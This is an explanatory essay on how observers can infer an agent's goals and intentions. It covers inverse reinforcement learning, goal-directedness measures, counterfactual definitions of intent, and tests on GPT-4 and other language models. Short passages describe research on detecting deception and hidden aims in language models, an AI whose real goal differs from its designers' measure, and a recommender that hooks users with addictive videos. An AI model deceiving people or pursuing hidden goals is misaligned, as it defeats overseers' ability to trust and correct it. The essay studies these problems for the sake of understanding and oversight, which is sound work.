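A nurse who hears that the robot is 60% likely to be going to Ward 6 may ask why. Statisticians measure how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another by its weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio in the first table. The robot's first turn has a weight of 1.10 and its second −0.69. Weights can be added, and these total 0.41, which is the logarithm of 1.5. The nurse could therefore be told, "It is probably going to Ward 6 because of its first turn, although its second turn suited a trip to the charger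 better."

Alshehri, Miller and Vered (2023), in *Explainable Goal Recognition*, use this idea to explain the output of goal recognition software. A longer account, *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues, 2024), analyses 864 explanations that people gave of an agent's likely goal. The explanations mostly pointed to one telling action. The software also picks out one action, and its choices matched human annotators' in over 73% of scenarios. It answers "Why this goal?" with the highest-scoring action and "Why not that goal?" with the lowest-scoring one. For "why not", it also uses a planner to find what the agent would have done if it had been pursuing that goal.

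In their example, an agent moves on a grid with three possible goals. Its first four moves are consistent with all three. It then moves right from cell 23, away from goal 1, and three moves later it moves up from cell 26, away from goal 3. The software's explanation for why the goal isn't goal 1 is that the agent moved right from cell 23 but would have moved up if it had been heading for goal 1.

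Each score is the logarithm of the odds after an action, so it includes all the earlier evidence. For goal 2 against goal 1, the last four scores are 0.28, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.85, so the moves themselves contributed 0.28, 0.23, 0.18 and 0.16. The software explains "Why goal 2?" by the last move because it has the highest score, although that move did the least to rule out goal 1.

This matters more when the evidence is mixed. The formula gives scores of 1.10 and 0.41 for the robot's two turns. If someone asked "Why not the charger?", the software would cite the second turn, even though that was the only turn that favoured the charger. Reporting each turn's separate weight (1.10 and −0.69) would avoid this mistake.

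### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Bayes' rule compares only the goals on the observer's list. An observer without a list can ask which goals are compatible with the agent's behaviour, and there is always more than one. Researchers usually describe the agent's goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover this function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

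Their proof, which Oh sets out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, starts from what it means for a policy to be optimal. In every situation s, the action that the agent chooses must lead to a future at least as good as any other action would:

Σ P(s′ | s, chosen action) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, other action) × V(s′)

V(s′) is the total reward the agent can expect from situation s′ onwards if it keeps to its policy, with later rewards counting for less. The reward for being in s drops out because it is the same whatever the agent does next. Since V is a weighted sum of rewards, doubling every reward doubles both sides and the inequality still holds. If every reward is zero, both sides are zero and the inequality holds for any policy.

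The robot's trips to Ward 6 therefore fit a reward of 1 for delivering there, a reward of 5, or no reward for anything. They may also fit a reward for reaching the blue sign beside the ward's door.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report Amin and Singh's distinction between ambiguities that are harmless and ones that matter. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, is harmless because it doesn't change what the agent prefers. Other ambiguities matter, such as whether the goal is the ward or the sign, but an observer can resolve them by watching an optimal agent in enough different surroundings. The zero reward is also easy to reject if the observer assumes the kind of noisy rationality that Baker and colleagues used, because an agent with nothing to gain or lose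 would act at random, and the robot doesn't.

### When the agent may be irrational

These remedies assume that the agent is optimal or makes only random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a robot might too. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer about an agent, in their case a human, without knowing how rational it is.

They describe an agent as a reward function R paired with a planner p that turns rewards into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to work out both R and p. To make this as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

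Even if we know an agent's entire policy π, every reward function is compatible with it, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

The natural reply is that such a planner is absurd and the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The table applies their pairs to the robot.

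| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Medicine at Ward 6 | Well, with a few faults |
| Nothing | It always does what this robot does |
| To do whatever this robot does | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid doing whatever this robot does | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| No medicine at Ward 6 | It does exactly what would be sensible if it wanted the opposite |

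All five pairs produce the same behaviour. Every pair must generate the policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The programs for the middle three are barely longer than that, so these pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. The last pair reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner in the first, which makes the program only slightly longer. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish a robot that wants to deliver from one that wants not to deliver and always fails.

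Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the three in the middle because it has to specify which of the agent's choices are mistakes and how bad each one is. They acknowledge that all these results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program.

People still judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and say nobody could have derived them from observation alone.

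With a machine, the observer may have other grounds for such assumptions. If the manufacturer trained the robot by rewarding deliveries, the manufacturer is unlikely to have kept a robot that always chose the worst action. That is a good reason to reject the last row of the table, but it comes from knowing how the robot was made. This knowledge doesn't help her decide between the ward and the sign if the sign hung beside the ward's door throughout training.

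### What an experiment adds

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof that more observation would not help in a case like the sign. Suppose that one robot looks for the ward and another for the sign, and that their trips so far have looked the same. The hospital is about to move the sign to a storeroom, and an observer who has only the records must predict where a robot will go afterwards. If she predicts the ward with probability q, she is right with probability q about the robot that looks for the ward and 1 − q about the one that looks for the sign. These probabilities add up to 1 however many identical records she has, so for at least one of the robots she is right at most half the time.

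According to the same paper, interventions, reliable declarations of preference or justified restrictions on the possibilities can settle such cases. The technician can intervene by moving the sign. If a robot that wants the ward would still go there 95% of the time, and one that follows the sign would go there only 5% of the time, a single trip to the ward favours the first explanation by 19 to 1. She could also restrict the possibilities by showing that the robot's camera cannot detect the sign.

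Moving the sign doesn't rule out the strange explanations in the table above, because they fit what the robot does in every situation, including when the sign is in the storeroom. The technician can reject them only by assuming something about how the robot plans.

An observer who knows an agent's goal and assumes it is perfectly rational may still be unable to predict what it will do, because she doesn't know what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works for its patients. Some new patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. The table shows two models of the disease that the AI might have learned, with the success rate each implies for these new patients.

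| The AI's model | Treatment A | Treatment B | What it would choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possibility | 80% | 20% | A |
| Another possibility | 40% | 80% | B |

Both models fit the data on the earlier patients perfectly, so nobody can tell from those data which treatment the AI would choose. However, Bellot and colleagues calculate from the data that the AI must expect A's success rate to be between 40 percentage points lower and 80 points higher than B's. Without data, the range would run from 100 points lower to 100 points higher.

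They prove when an observer can go further and rule out a decision completely. This is more likely if the new condition was already common in the data. Experiments that change some of the relevant conditions also narrow the range. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI whose real goal differs from the one its designers measure. If at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the designers' measure are also healthy by the AI's own, the range widens to between 64 points lower and 82 points higher. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the full range remains possible. Partial knowledge of the goal is therefore useful. This result is more hopeful than Armstrong and Mindermann's, but it depends on assuming that the AI is rational.

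Even under these assumptions, behaviour doesn't reveal whether an AI intends to be fair. Bellot and colleagues say that an AI "intends" to be fair if, by its own model, the outcome for a person would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with that belief, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be unfair, or that it is close to fair.

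### How strongly does the agent pursue any goal?

An observer may not need to know an agent's exact goal to ask whether it is pursuing one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. This measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is how much better than chance a goal predicts what the agent does.

The calculation starts with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For every level of success an agent could have, MacDermott and colleagues construct the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing except the goal and the level of success. In simple settings these policies have the same form as Baker's, with β again measuring reliability. The score is that of the policy that best predicts the agent:

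score = highest value, over all β, of the average of [log P_β(action | situation) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, so guessing at random scores log(1/n). If the agent makes several decisions in a row, their terms are added before averaging.

In the paper's example, a mouse finds cheese on its left or right equally often and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the mouse actually does is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always runs towards the cheese is perfectly predictable, so it scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

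A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The calculation allows β to be negative, which describes an agent that prefers the worst outcome, and with a large negative β it predicts this mouse's behaviour perfectly. A robot that reliably kept medicine away from Ward 6 would therefore score as high as one that reliably delivered it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the score measures how unlikely the agent's results are to be accidental, and neither mouse's results are likely to be. They suggest making the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance, though they keep the simpler version in the paper.

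An agent cannot score above zero for something it cannot influence, such as the robot passing the noticeboard on its only way out of the pharmacy.

An observer who doesn't know the agent's utility function can search through many and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this with an agent that had to cross a small grid to a goal beside a cliff. They made the task easier in stages by extending the goal from one square to four. The score for the agent's actual goal fell because more policies would now succeed, which made success weaker evidence of trying. But the highest score in the search stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than its actual goal, for which it was optimal.

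The search can also find a trivial goal. If the utility function can reward the actions themselves, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its "goal" can be to do whatever it does. This is another form of one of Armstrong and Mindermann's strange pairs. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring goals only over outcomes, such as where the agent ends up. They therefore think we would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

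Recordings alone are not enough to compute the score, because the observer must be able to run other policies in the same surroundings or in a simulation. The score also covers only the situations the agent meets, so it can't show whether the agent's goal is the ward or the sign until somebody moves the sign.

Behaviour also can't always show whether an agent is pursuing something as a means or as an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect a result only through an intermediate step, the agent scores at least as high for the step as for the result. Suppose the robot can affect a patient's recovery only by getting medicine to the ward. Its behaviour is then at least as strong evidence that it is just trying to deliver the medicine as that it is trying to help the patient recover.

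## How is an intended result told apart from a side effect?

The robot's motor might be so loud that it wakes patients whenever it delivers at night. A policy graph would then give waking them the same intention score as the delivery, because the two always happen together. But a nurse would find it odd to be told that the robot goes to Ward 6 to wake people up.

People don't intend everything they foresee, which is a problem for formal logics of intention. Suppose someone intends to deliver medicine and knows that this will wake patients. In some logics, we can wrongly conclude that she also intends to wake them. Logicians call this the problem of side effects, and *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that a recent theory still has it. Several researchers who study machines instead ask what the agent would have done if the result had been certain to happen anyway.

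### A causal model of one night

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on the others. The robot's night trip needs only three variables:

- A is 1 if the robot makes the delivery and 0 if it stays in the pharmacy.
- M is 1 if the medicine reaches the ward.
- W is 1 if patients wake up.

The equations M = A and W = A match the recordings, and they also let us work out what would happen if somebody stepped in. If a porter brings the medicine by hand, we replace M = A with M = 1 and keep W = A. The medicine now arrives whatever the robot does, but patients still wake only if the robot comes. Such a change is called an intervention, and it separates two results that always occur together in the recordings.

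We also need to know how good each outcome is for the robot. Suppose it gets 10 points if the medicine arrives, and loses 2 if patients wake and 1 for the battery charge it uses. A delivery is then worth 7 points and staying in the pharmacy is worth 0.

### What if the result were certain anyway?

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends a result if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that result. The table applies this idea to the robot.

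| What is certain to happen anyway | Points for delivering | Points for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 0 |
| Patients wake | 7 | −2 |
| The medicine arrives | 7 | 10 |
| Both | 7 | 8 |

If the medicine were certain to arrive anyway, the robot would do better to stay, so it intends to affect whether the medicine arrives. Waking the patients is not its reason for going, because it would still do better to go if they were certain to wake anyway.

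The full definition allows for several reasons at once. An agent intends to affect the variables O by doing a if O is part of a set O′ that meets two conditions:

1. Some alternative action a′ would be at least as good as a if the variables in O′ took the values that a would give them.
2. No smaller part of O′ is enough to make this true.

The first condition covers a man who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. He would plant it even if one were certain to die anyway, so the deaths pass the test only together. The second condition excludes side effects. In the last row of the table, the robot would do better to stay, but the medicine alone is enough to explain why.

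An agent can intend to affect something without intending the result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a particular outcome only if it considers that outcome possible and no other possible value of the same variable would be better for the agent.

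Whether a result is intended or a side effect depends on which alternatives the observer considers. In one example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both results, but if it is a second job that pays the same and would please his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend.

Whether a result counts as intended also depends on the choice of variables. In the well-known trolley puzzle, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one man. The person who pulls the lever doesn't intend the man's death, because they would have pulled it even if he were going to survive. In a variant, the side track loops back to the main one, and only hitting the man will stop the trolley. Here the person intends to hit him but not to kill him if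 the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, but intends his death too if one variable covers both. Similarly, a technician who used a single variable for "the medicine arrives and patients wake" would find that the robot intended both.

### Where two definitions disagree

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) keeps the central idea but changes what the agent can intend. In the simplest version, an agent that took action *a* intended to cause outcome *o* if another action *a′* would have been just as good for the agent if it were also guaranteed to cause *o*. The robot passes this test for the medicine but not for waking patients.

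Their final definition also takes account of the setting, which means everything that chance decides, such as whether a porter happens to be going to Ward 6 tonight. An agent with policy π intentionally causes outcomes o in setting e if:

1. There is a set of outcomes Y that includes o, and a set of settings W that includes e.
2. Some alternative policy π̂ would have at least as high an expected utility as π if, in the settings W, the outcomes Y were the same as under π.
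3. No smaller sets of outcomes or settings satisfy the second condition.

The two definitions give different results for an algorithm that recommends videos and gains utility when the user keeps watching. The algorithm can hook users with addictive videos. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible outcome for the algorithm, although it cannot make anyone fall asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an intended outcome to be the best one possible, so on their definition the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep but does not intend the viewing it causes with addictive videos. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the opposite answer in both cases. It doesn't require the best outcome, and its third condition excludes cases where the user would have "watched" whatever the algorithm did.

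Their answer seems right, since the algorithm chose the addictive videos to keep people watching and had no influence over who fell asleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed a related difficulty with results that depend heavily on chance. They thought it more natural to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the top prize than that he intends to.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes it can influence. They also prove that, for an outcome to be intended, the causal model must contain a path from the agent's decision through the outcome to its utility. If waking patients did not affect the robot's utility, even indirectly, there would be no such path and the robot could not have intended to wake them. A path is not enough to show an intention, however, because a robot that loses points for waking patients also has one.

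Whether an agent intended a result depends on the agent's own model of the world. In an example that both papers discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not believe the pedestrian was his uncle, so he did not intend this death.

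### When the law counts a side effect as intended

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) notes that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner never count side effects as intended. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) shows why criminal law must also account for side effects. A man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He doesn't want the passengers to die, and the definitions above don't count their deaths as intended. But a jury in England and Wales may find that he intended to kill if death or serious injury was virtually certain and he knew it. Lawyers call this oblique intent. The Model Penal Code, which many US states have adopted at least in part, instead places acting "knowingly" between acting on purpose and acting recklessly.

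Ashton defines oblique intent with a threshold, C. The agent obliquely intends a side effect if either of these is true:

P(side effect | action) > C

P(side effect | action, and the intended result happens) > C

The second condition covers a bomb that has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive, but they are certain to die if the plan works.

If C = 0.95 and the robot expects to wake patients, it obliquely intends to wake them. The definition does not depend on what the agent wants, so recordings are more useful here than for direct intent. They can show that waking was almost certain, but not that the robot expected it.

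### Testing an agent that nobody can read

Nobody can look up the points or beliefs of an opaque agent, so Ward and colleagues offer a version of their definition that uses only behaviour. Under this version, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when someone guarantees that outcome. The technician could have a porter take the medicine to Ward 6, then tell the robot that the medicine has arrived. If the robot then stays in the pharmacy, this is evidence that it intended to deliver the medicine. She could also choose a night when the whole ward is already awake. If the robot still sets off, waking people was not its reason for going.

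This differs from cancelling the order, which takes the goal away. Here the goal remains, but somebody else has already achieved it. The test makes several demands:

- The technician must be able to bring about the outcome without changing anything else that the robot responds to.
- The robot must be able to detect the change and adapt to it. A robot that follows a fixed timetable will leave anyway, and the test will not credit it with an intention to deliver.
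- If the robot may have several reasons, she has to guarantee different combinations of results. Ten results have 1,023 possible combinations, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking them all is not feasible in practice.

They prove that the behavioural version agrees with the full definition if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Without such assumptions, the test attributes intentions very widely. A thermostat, for example, would pass because it switches the heating off if somebody else warms the room.

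Some agents learn which action to take in each situation without learning to predict its consequences. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such agents can still have intentions. A technician could test such an agent, but a change in its behaviour would be weak evidence of what it expected to happen.

### Trials on a game-playing agent and GPT-4

Ward and colleagues applied the test to existing results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels where the coin was at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this agent, it still went on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although it had collected the coin in training. A second agent had trained on levels with the coin in many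 different places. It stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They guaranteed an outcome by saying in the prompt that it would happen, then checked whether the meaning of the reply changed. In one trial, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical attention.

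In another trial, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already said the word and continued if the user had said "apple" instead. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then moved on to "banana". This suggests that the test can detect intended means as well as ends.

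In the most instructive trial, which went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it had not intended to teach this. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4. The same problem could affect the aspirin trial, since mentioning an ambulance may also change which advice is appropriate.

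These were individual demonstrations on a model that is now old. Later studies of deception in language models tried other ways to detect an aim. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) gives models pairs of equally difficult tasks with different correct answers. A model that aims only to be correct should do about equally well on both, so the paper treats uneven results as a sign of a hidden aim. This is weaker evidence than an intervention provides, because a habit of favoring one kind of answer would also produce uneven results.

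Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like deception, though the system has no aim of deceiving anyone. To test for an aim, he looks at the scores a model gives to possible answers before it picks one, and checks whether it favours a falsehood more when the falsehood protects a gain. In experiments on two families of models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the mechanism it seemed to show. In other tests, changing what the recipient knew did change the model's preference for deceiving them. Shkolnikov adds that even this doesn't show where the aim came from, since the prompt or the training may have supplied it.

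### Intent, negligence or accident?

After an accident, investigators want to know whether the agent intended the harm, but they can't repeat the event with a guaranteed outcome. Cano Córdoba and colleagues designed their intention-quotient for such cases. It compares the agent's policy with the best and worst policies for causing an event. To assess a whole sequence of events, they average the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more influence, or a larger scope of agency.

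They tested this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck hides the pedestrian, and the road is slippery. The quotient was 0.73, but the scope was only 0.18 because no driver could have done much to change the outcome. The program therefore examined similar scenarios with a drier road, a clear view or a less careful pedestrian. If the scope reached at least 0.5, it counted a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it. The researchers compared three drivers.

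| How the driver behaves | Scenarios examined | Scope of agency | Intention-quotient | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Evidence of intent |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.64 | 0.53 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.50 | 0.14 | Evidence against intent |

The cautious driver's collision looks like an accident. *Towards Responsible AI* interprets an intermediate quotient, like the second driver's, as a sign of recklessness or negligence. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), a reckless agent knows about the risk and takes too few precautions, while a negligent one doesn't know about it, though perhaps it should. The quotient can't distinguish the two because it doesn't include what the agent believes.

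The results match how the researchers built the drivers, but nobody has checked them against people's judgements. *Towards Responsible AI* calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and suggests adjusting them to the standard of proof, which is higher in a criminal trial than in a civil one.

An agent's false beliefs can also make a fault look like an intention under this measure. *Towards Responsible AI* describes a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and speeds up to 80. The car appears to speed on purpose in slow areas, although it is trying to obey the limit. The thesis defends this result, arguing that other road users face the same danger either way. That danger may be reason enough to take the car off the road, but an engineer who believed the explanation would look for a bad goal instead of repairing the sign reader.

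The measure also fails on the robot that wakes patients. If the robot always delivers, it wakes them with probability 1, and it could have reduced this to 0 by staying in the pharmacy. The quotient and the scope are therefore both 1, which counts as evidence that the robot intends to wake patients.

The observer can try to avoid this by comparing only policies that deliver the medicine. If they all wake patients, the scope is zero and the observer can draw no conclusion. But suppose the short corridor wakes patients on 90% of trips and the long one on only 10%, and the robot always takes the short one to save time. The scope is now 0.8 and the quotient is 1 again. The guaranteed-outcome test gives a better answer. The robot would still take the short corridor if everyone were already awake, so it is indifferent to the patients' sleep and does not aim to disturb it.

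An indifferent robot may still deserve criticism, or its manufacturer may. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately from intention:

blame = (increase in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost of the better action) ÷ N

N sets how much the cost of avoiding an outcome reduces the blame for it. N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the cost reduces the blame. If the long corridor costs 2 points more and N is 10, the blame for waking patients is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

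The probabilities need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug that kills a patient with a heart condition. He believed the drug was safe, but only because he hadn't read its warnings. They would judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings. Similarly, if the manufacturer never measured the robot's noise at night, we can use the probability it would have found by testing.

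Some authors look for intent in a system's design. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward's definition to the designers' choices, so a result is intentional if it is the reason they built the system that way. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a reward for getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. A broad goal that leads to foreseeable harm, such as maximising engagement at all costs, might instead point to recklessness or negligence. A manufacturer that rewarded its robot only for speed, and gave no thought to sleeping patients, would be closer to the second case.

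## Do intentions explain what language-model agents do?

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to schedule deliveries. The model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. A program passes it the wards' requests and carries out its decisions, and the two together form a language-model agent. One morning the agent sends the robot to Ward 9 before Ward 6, although Ward 6 asked first. When the nurse on Ward 6 asks why, it answers that a patient on Ward 9 urgently needed antibiotics. She can't check this by reading the model's weights, and a system that has learned from human writing can give a sensible reason whether or not it is the real one.

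### Goals written in plain English

Some language-model agents keep their goals in a file that anyone can read. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a text file containing its backstory, goals, observations and plans. The program picks out the memories that matter, and the language model uses them to draw general conclusions and plan the day. One agent, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and changed its plans to suit them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without this goal, little would connect the agent's conversations or explain why a party took shape.

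This design resembles a BDI agent, except that a language model connects the goal to the action instead of written rules. The goal in the file therefore may not guide what the agent does, just as the line "current goal: Ward 6" may not when a neural network steers the robot. A researcher can test the goal's effect by editing it and seeing whether the agent spends its day differently.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

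Even if the scheduler's goal is to serve urgent cases first, this explains the trip to Ward 9 only if it believed that the case there was urgent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether crediting language models with beliefs helps an observer predict what they will do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Medicine: does this patient have chronic kidney disease? The patients came from a US health survey.
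- A game: is this player the werewolf? In Werewolf, players try to work out which of them has a secret hostile role.
- Social science: in this experiment, did people in condition A score higher on average than people in condition B?

Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely the answer was to be yes, and the other 13 asked for a decision. One of the decision questions, such as whether to screen the patient, left the model to judge the stakes. The other 12 stated the stakes, presenting each of four levels in three forms that should lead to the same choice. The table shows the kidney questions and the choices a consistent model would make if it thought the disease 25% likely.

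| Screen if the probability is at least | Points won on a bet if the patient has the disease, against 1 lost if not | How many times worse a missed case is than a needless screening | Choice at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 | No |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| 5% | 19 | 19 | Yes |

Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single hidden number, z, lies behind all of a model's answers about a case. They interpreted z as its degree of belief, from 0 to 1. For each decision they used the rule

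log-odds of yes = α + β × (log-odds of z)

where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p ÷ (1 − p)). The values of α and β belong to the question, and z belongs to the case. β has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this the test would be empty, because one number can encode any pattern of answers if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough.

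Smolin and Wilder fitted the rule on some of the cases and tested it on cases they had set aside. They estimated z from a model's three likelihood answers and predicted its 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, when a model had responded differently to two cases, the predictions put them in the right order 80 to 95% of the time (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in these models' responses (R²). Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or using a more flexible rule did not noticeably improve the predictions.

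The harder test was to predict responses of a kind that the observer had never seen. For this, Smolin and Wilder put the stated threshold, τ, into the rule:

log-odds of yes = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of τ)

If α is 0, β is 4 and the model gives the disease a 25% probability, it will recommend screening about 76% of the time when the threshold is 20%, but only 16% of the time when the threshold is one-third. Smolin and Wilder fitted this rule on two of the three forms of question and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then tried both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and had an R² of roughly 60 to 80%. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than before.

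Weaker models also responded to the form of the question. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision without one. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

These results are good evidence that an observer can usefully attribute beliefs to the best models, at least about yes-or-no questions. They are much weaker evidence about goals, because 12 of the 13 decisions came with instructions about what to care about, so nobody had to infer the model's goals. An observer could ask the scheduler how urgent each case is and predict how it would apply a rule for urgent cases, but could not predict which rule it would adopt if the hospital gave it none. All the tasks were also single decisions, whereas an intention guides an agent through many steps. Some of the success may come from the cases themselves, because an elderly patient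 with diabetes will look riskier than a healthy student however the question is worded.

The evidence on goals is thinner. Anthropic's 2025 welfare assessment of its Claude 4 models, partly carried out by the research organisation Eleos AI, found that Claude had consistent preferences across several kinds of experiment (quoted in Daily Nous, 2025). Claude avoided tasks that could contribute to real harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical ones. Such preferences are closer to desires than to intentions, because they show which tasks a model favours but not what it is trying to achieve during one. Ward and colleagues tested intentions more directly by guaranteeing an outcome to see whether GPT-4 stopped pursuing it, but their trials covered only a few conversations.

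### Do language models have intentions at all?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide this question in two. They first ask whether language models represent the world internally, and argue that they do. Part of their evidence comes from a network that learned to play Othello. Researchers removed all games that started with a particular one of the four possible first moves from its training data. The network later played those games as well as the others, so it had not simply memorised games the way Ned Block's machine memorised conversations.

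They then ask whether language models act stably enough to count as pursuing goals, and leave the question open. Their best evidence that models do comes from coding agents, which break a large task into smaller goals, edit several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. These agents often write a list of steps and then follow it. We can naturally describe such an agent as having beliefs about the code, a desire to meet the user's specification, and an intention to carry out its current plan.

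Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution: agents get their goals from users, each session usually starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may leave competing tendencies with no clear order among them. The first seems the weakest objection to explaining agents by their intentions. A nurse can intend to carry out a doctor's instruction, and the order to go to Ward 6 guides the robot's trip even though somebody else gave it.

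They consider instability a more serious objection. A small change in the wording of a request can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal in different ways. They suggest two replies. Each session may be a separate agent with its own goals, so that one wants to win at chess while another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, the different outputs may all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models responded similarly when the same stakes came in a different form, which weakens the objection for beliefs but doesn't settle it for goals.

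The dispute also concerns language. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) starts from the idea that a language model, like a photocopier or a library, passes on what people have written. Its words could then get their meaning from human authors. But models can also invent a name for something new, and no earlier author gave that name its meaning. If the name refers to anything, one explanation is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald note that interpretationists such as Dennett can accept this explanation.

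Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in the opposite direction, concluding that models' words are meaningless because models lack the right intentions. Both arguments depend on a prior judgement about what the model is doing.

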